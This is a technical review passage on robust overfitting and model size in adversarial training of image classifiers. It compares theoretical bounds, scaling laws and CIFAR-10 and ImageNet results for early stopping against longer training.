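The short runs of Dong and colleagues show how much each choice matters. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, with the usual copied labels and with labels fitted to reduce label noise. These are the robust errors under AutoAttack:

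| Network | Copied labels, best | Copied labels, final | Fitted labels, best | Fitted labels, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.7% | 58.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| WRN-28-5 | 50.2% | 57.1% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 47.7% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 46.3% |

With copied labels, the largest network at the end of training was less robust than the smallest one at its best checkpoint. Moving from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 lowered the best robust error by about five points, while stopping at the best checkpoint instead of training to the end lowered robust error by six or seven. A larger network is still the better choice if enough compute is available, but only with early stopping or another way to keep robust error from rising later in training.

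### Label noise and the need for larger networks

Dong and colleagues suggest that label noise may partly explain why robust generalisation needs larger networks. They argue that noise raises variance, and that reducing that variance may require more capacity. They don't test this explanation.

Extra capacity does not always lower variance, though. As in model-wise double descent, a network that is still far from fitting its attacked images could gain variance as it gets wider. Yu and colleagues also found that bias made up most of the error of adversarially trained networks on clean images, which limits how much lowering variance could help.

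The table allows a rough test. If large networks are more robust mainly because they cope better with label noise, their advantage should shrink when the labels improve. It did not shrink when fitted labels replaced copied ones. WRN-34-10's lead over ResNet-18 went from 4.9 to 5.1 points at the best checkpoint and from 4.6 to 4.9 points at the final checkpoint.

A weakness of this test is that each network learned from labels produced by an earlier network of the same architecture, so WRN-34-10 probably had better labels than ResNet-18. Giving all three networks the same fitted labels would remove that difference. For now, the simpler explanation from Mądry and colleagues seems more likely: separating classes under attack takes a more complicated function, which small networks can't represent well.

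### A lower bound for smooth interpolation

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a different reason for using large networks. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. A function with a small Lipschitz constant is hard to attack because a small perturbation can't change its output much.

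Suppose that a function f has p adjustable weights and that a trainer fits it to n examples with d dimensions each. The labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the average squared training error is below the noise level by some amount γ, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. A network with only about n weights can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must be of order √d or more. To keep the constant from growing with d, it needs about nd weights.

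The proof starts from one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same output for almost every input, a property related to isoperimetry. The chance that such a function matches n random labels is therefore about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p weights contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

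For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 150 million. WRN-28-5 has 9 million weights, which makes √(nd/p) about 4. By this estimate, a smooth fit to noisy labels would need a network about 17 times larger. But natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. If their effective dimension were 100, nd would be 5 million, and WRN-28-5 would be large enough.

Bubeck and Sellke make a similar estimate for ImageNet, which they call highly speculative. They assume 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count, and get 10 to 100 billion weights. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Robust ImageNet networks usually train on a subset of about 1.3 million images, which would lower the estimate tenfold. Using a published estimate of the effective dimension, about 40, would lower it much further, although Bubeck and Sellke warn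 that such figures may not suit their theorem.

The theorem does not show that every robust network must be large. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the size requirement by ending training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite the 2020 experiments as support. The requirement still applies to a long run that goes on to fit the noise. If the second descent requires a close fit to noisy labels, it should favour large networks, which agrees with the pattern across network widths in the 1,000-epoch runs.

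That argument requires random noise in the assigned labels. The implicit label noise that Dong and colleagues describe may not qualify, because a label that is wrong in the same way every time adds no variance.

Smoothness also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. To show that about nd weights are enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump with the right label at each training point. In high dimensions, a new input is usually far from all of the bumps, so the function returns zero whatever the correct label is. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further kinds of data and functions with several outputs, but such bounds concern the fit to the training data, not the test error.

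### More parameters can reduce robustness

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated error under attack directly in a simpler model, a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N output weights. The true response is a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs plus noise, and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. They derived an exact formula for this error for the network that minimises the adversarial training loss, in the limit where N, d and the number of examples n grow in proportion.

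Without an attack, the error has its usual peak where the number of parameters N equals the number of examples n, and it is lowest with infinitely many parameters. But with three examples per dimension, no noise and an attack radius of up to 0.5, the error under attack is lowest at a finite N somewhat above n, and adding more parameters raises it. With more examples per dimension, the network with the lowest error under attack can have fewer parameters than examples.

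At a radius of 1 or more, the error rises to a peak as N grows and then falls, but the network never does better than always predicting zero. This result has little bearing on image classifiers because the attack is so strong. The true weights have length 1, so an attack of radius 1 can shift the true response by a full standard deviation, and even the true function would do no better than predicting zero. The results at small radii are more relevant to CIFAR-10, where an attack of 8/255 rarely changes what an image shows.

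The formula describes networks trained to the minimum of their loss. Rice and colleagues found that, with early stopping, robust error kept improving as networks got wider. The harm from extra parameters in the random-features model may therefore come partly from fitting the training set too closely. If so, a large network could still be the best choice when training is stopped early.

### More data can raise clean error

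Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, varied the number of training examples instead. They studied a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes, in which feature j has mean μⱼ in one class and −μⱼ in the other. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε, and every weight must lie between −W and W. Their main theorem covers the loss on clean test data, and it has three cases:

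- With a weak attack, more data always lowers the loss.
- With an attack slightly weaker than the features, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the dataset grows.
- With an attack at least as strong as the features, the loss rises once the dataset is large enough.

The third case is easy to derive. Let mⱼ be the training-set average of feature j multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The attack reduces the benefit of using the feature by ε, so adversarial training chooses

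$$w_j=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(m_j) & \text{if } |m_j|>\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As the dataset grows, mⱼ settles near μⱼ, so if μⱼ is smaller than ε, the classifier learns to ignore the feature. In that case, more data raises the loss on clean inputs, where the feature is useful, but helps on attacked inputs, where the feature would point to the wrong class on average.

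The double descent in the second case does not follow from these definitions. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the average weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_j]=W\Big[\Phi\Big(\tfrac{(\mu_j-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma_j}\Big)-\Phi\Big(-\tfrac{(\mu_j+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma_j}\Big)\Big]$$

When ε is below μⱼ, the first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so the average weight always increases and the clean loss always falls. The double descent is therefore doubtful in this model, although Nakkiran and colleagues observed double descent over dataset size in ordinary training. Min and colleagues also found that more data raised clean error in experiments with other simple models.

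### Why the theories do not conflict

These results seem to disagree about whether size and data help, but they answer different questions:

| Work | What varies | What stays fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Number of weights | The dataset, with a fit below the noise level | Smoothness |
| Hassani and Javanmard | Number of parameters per example | Examples per dimension, the radius and complete training | Error under attack |
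| Min and colleagues | Number of examples | The type of classifier, the radius and complete training | Error without an attack |
| Dong and colleagues | Epochs and network width | The dataset and the radius | Error under PGD-10 |

Fitting noisy labels smoothly may take many weights, but a network that does so may still be less robust than a small network that doesn't fit them. Hassani and Javanmard make this point, noting that a smaller model can fit its training data imperfectly and have a small Lipschitz constant. Extra data can raise clean error without raising error under attack.

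None of the three theories models how test error changes during training, so they don't predict a second descent. They do undermine any simple rule that increasing model complexity, by adding weights or epochs, must eventually make a network more robust.

### Scaling laws

In practice, robustness has improved when researchers increased network size and data together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With N weights and D images of perfect quality, their formula for the loss is

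$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs. When the images are good, increasing N and D at about the same rate takes the least compute to reach a given loss.

They then tested the formula with the computing budget of the previous best network, which had 267 million weights and a robust error of 29.3% under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 28.4%. The earlier network had been too large for its budget, so using a larger network is a poor choice when it means training on less data. With a bigger budget, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 26.3%.

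These laws don't describe robust overfitting on a small dataset. The training runs they are based on used almost every image only once, so the networks had little chance to memorise individual images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change what an image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 of these, about 7% of the full test set, no longer clearly showed the labelled object. This is direct evidence that an attack of 8/255 can make an image's original label wrong.

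The evidence doesn't show that attacked images that fool people cause robust overfitting. The researchers attacked a very robust network, and attacks on such networks tend to fool people more often than attacks on weaker ones. They report preliminary signs that attacked training images also fool people, but the share that do could be much smaller for the networks in the original dispute.

### Robustness results in 2025 and 2026

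Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the newest entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, dated from 2024. The leaders on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both used MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report newer results in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They trained classifiers on generated images and made the classifiers' internal features resemble those of a diffusion model.

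| Dataset and radius | Network | Approximate weights | Training | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 365 million | 500 million samples | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 365 million | MeanSparse added after training | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 86 million | 50 million generated images, 2,000 epochs | 28.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 200 million | MeanSparse added after training | 37.9% |
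| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 90 million | Pretrained, then 4 million generated images | 43.6% |

ViT-B/2 and Swin-L are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network. In Huang and colleagues' work, ViT-B/2 comes within two points of the original WRN-94-16 with about a quarter of the weights. Both ImageNet networks have far fewer than the 10 billion weights in the speculative estimate from 2021.

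Epoch counts can be misleading for these runs. The 500 million samples used to train WRN-94-16 equal 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images. One image in eight came from the original CIFAR-10 training set, so the network saw each original about 1,250 times, more often than in the 1,000-epoch runs of Dong and colleagues. It saw each generated image only once or twice. Repeating the originals this often did not prevent a good final result when most of the training data were new.

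ImageNet runs usually last far fewer epochs than CIFAR-10 runs. ImageNet has many more images, so each epoch takes far more computation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a robust Swin-L trained for 300 epochs against three-step PGD, with a cosine schedule and strong data augmentation.

### Whether robust overfitting still matters

Robust overfitting remains a problem when training on a small, fixed dataset. Huang and colleagues still treat it as a known weakness of adversarial training and call generated data arguably the most effective remedy so far. Wang and colleagues' results support this, as the gap between their best and final checkpoints almost disappeared when they used at least 500,000 generated images.

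Methods designed for small datasets also help less when data are plentiful. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a modified training loss called IKL lowered the robust error of a WRN-34-10 by 1.9 points without generated images. With 20 million generated images, it lowered the robust error of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.4 points and slightly reduced clean accuracy. The networks differ, but one would expect a smaller benefit if there were little overfitting left to prevent.

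For the largest CIFAR-10 networks, the main limits are now the amount and quality of the data, the available computing power, and attacks that change images so that their labels are wrong. It is less clear whether large ImageNet networks still overfit, because papers usually report only their final error. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, generated images lowered the robust error of a ConvNeXt-B by about five points. More data therefore still helps on ImageNet, but it could help even if the error never rises late in training.

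Generated data are not always an option, because a diffusion model needs enough real images to learn from, and one trained on a very small dataset may mostly copy it. Someone training on a medical or industrial dataset of a few thousand images could still have to choose between stopping early and training for much longer.

### Stopping early or training on

At the ResNet-18's logged speed, a run that cuts the learning rate at epoch 60 could stop at epoch 70, after about six and a half hours. A run of 1,000 epochs would take 14 times as long.

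The extra computation could instead go toward better labels, a larger network or generated images. The next table compares these options on CIFAR-10, using results from Dong and colleagues and, for generated images, from Wang and colleagues. The unit of computation is one epoch of WRN-28-5, on the assumption that computation per epoch is proportional to the number of weights.

| Option | Approximate computation | Best robust error under AutoAttack |
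|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-5, early stopping | 160 | 50.2% |
| WRN-28-5, fitted labels | 320 | 48.5% |
| WRN-34-10, early stopping | 800 | 47.7% |
| WRN-28-5, 1,000 epochs | 1,000 | Not published |
| WRN-34-10, fitted labels | 1,600 | 45.8% |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | 1,600 | 36.7% |

The computation for the last row excludes generating the images, but Wang and colleagues have released theirs for others to use. Training recipes also differ between papers. Huang and colleagues list a robust error of 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training of a WRN-34-10 over 200 epochs, three points lower than this table shows for the same architecture. Small differences between rows from different papers therefore mean little, but the advantage from generated images is much larger.

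The 1,000-epoch run would justify its extra computation only if its robust error fell below about 47.7%, a level the larger network reaches with early stopping and less computation. That is 2.5 points below the best checkpoint of the short WRN-28-5 run, and no published result shows a second descent reaching that level at a radius of 8/255. The 800-epoch baseline of Wang and colleagues is discouraging because its robust error ended far above its minimum.

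Someone who must deploy a small network can't switch to a larger one, so the alternative to the long training run is to use fitted labels, which takes about a third of the computation.

Continuing to train does not have to sacrifice robustness, because the trainer can keep the early checkpoint and return to it if robust error never recovers. The main drawback is the extra computation. A long run makes most sense when the dataset is small, no good image generator exists and the attack radius is modest, since Dong and colleagues found that the second minimum in robust error could match or beat the first at about 4/255. Even then, the trainer should compare the early and late checkpoints with AutoAttack on held-out images before choosing the later one.
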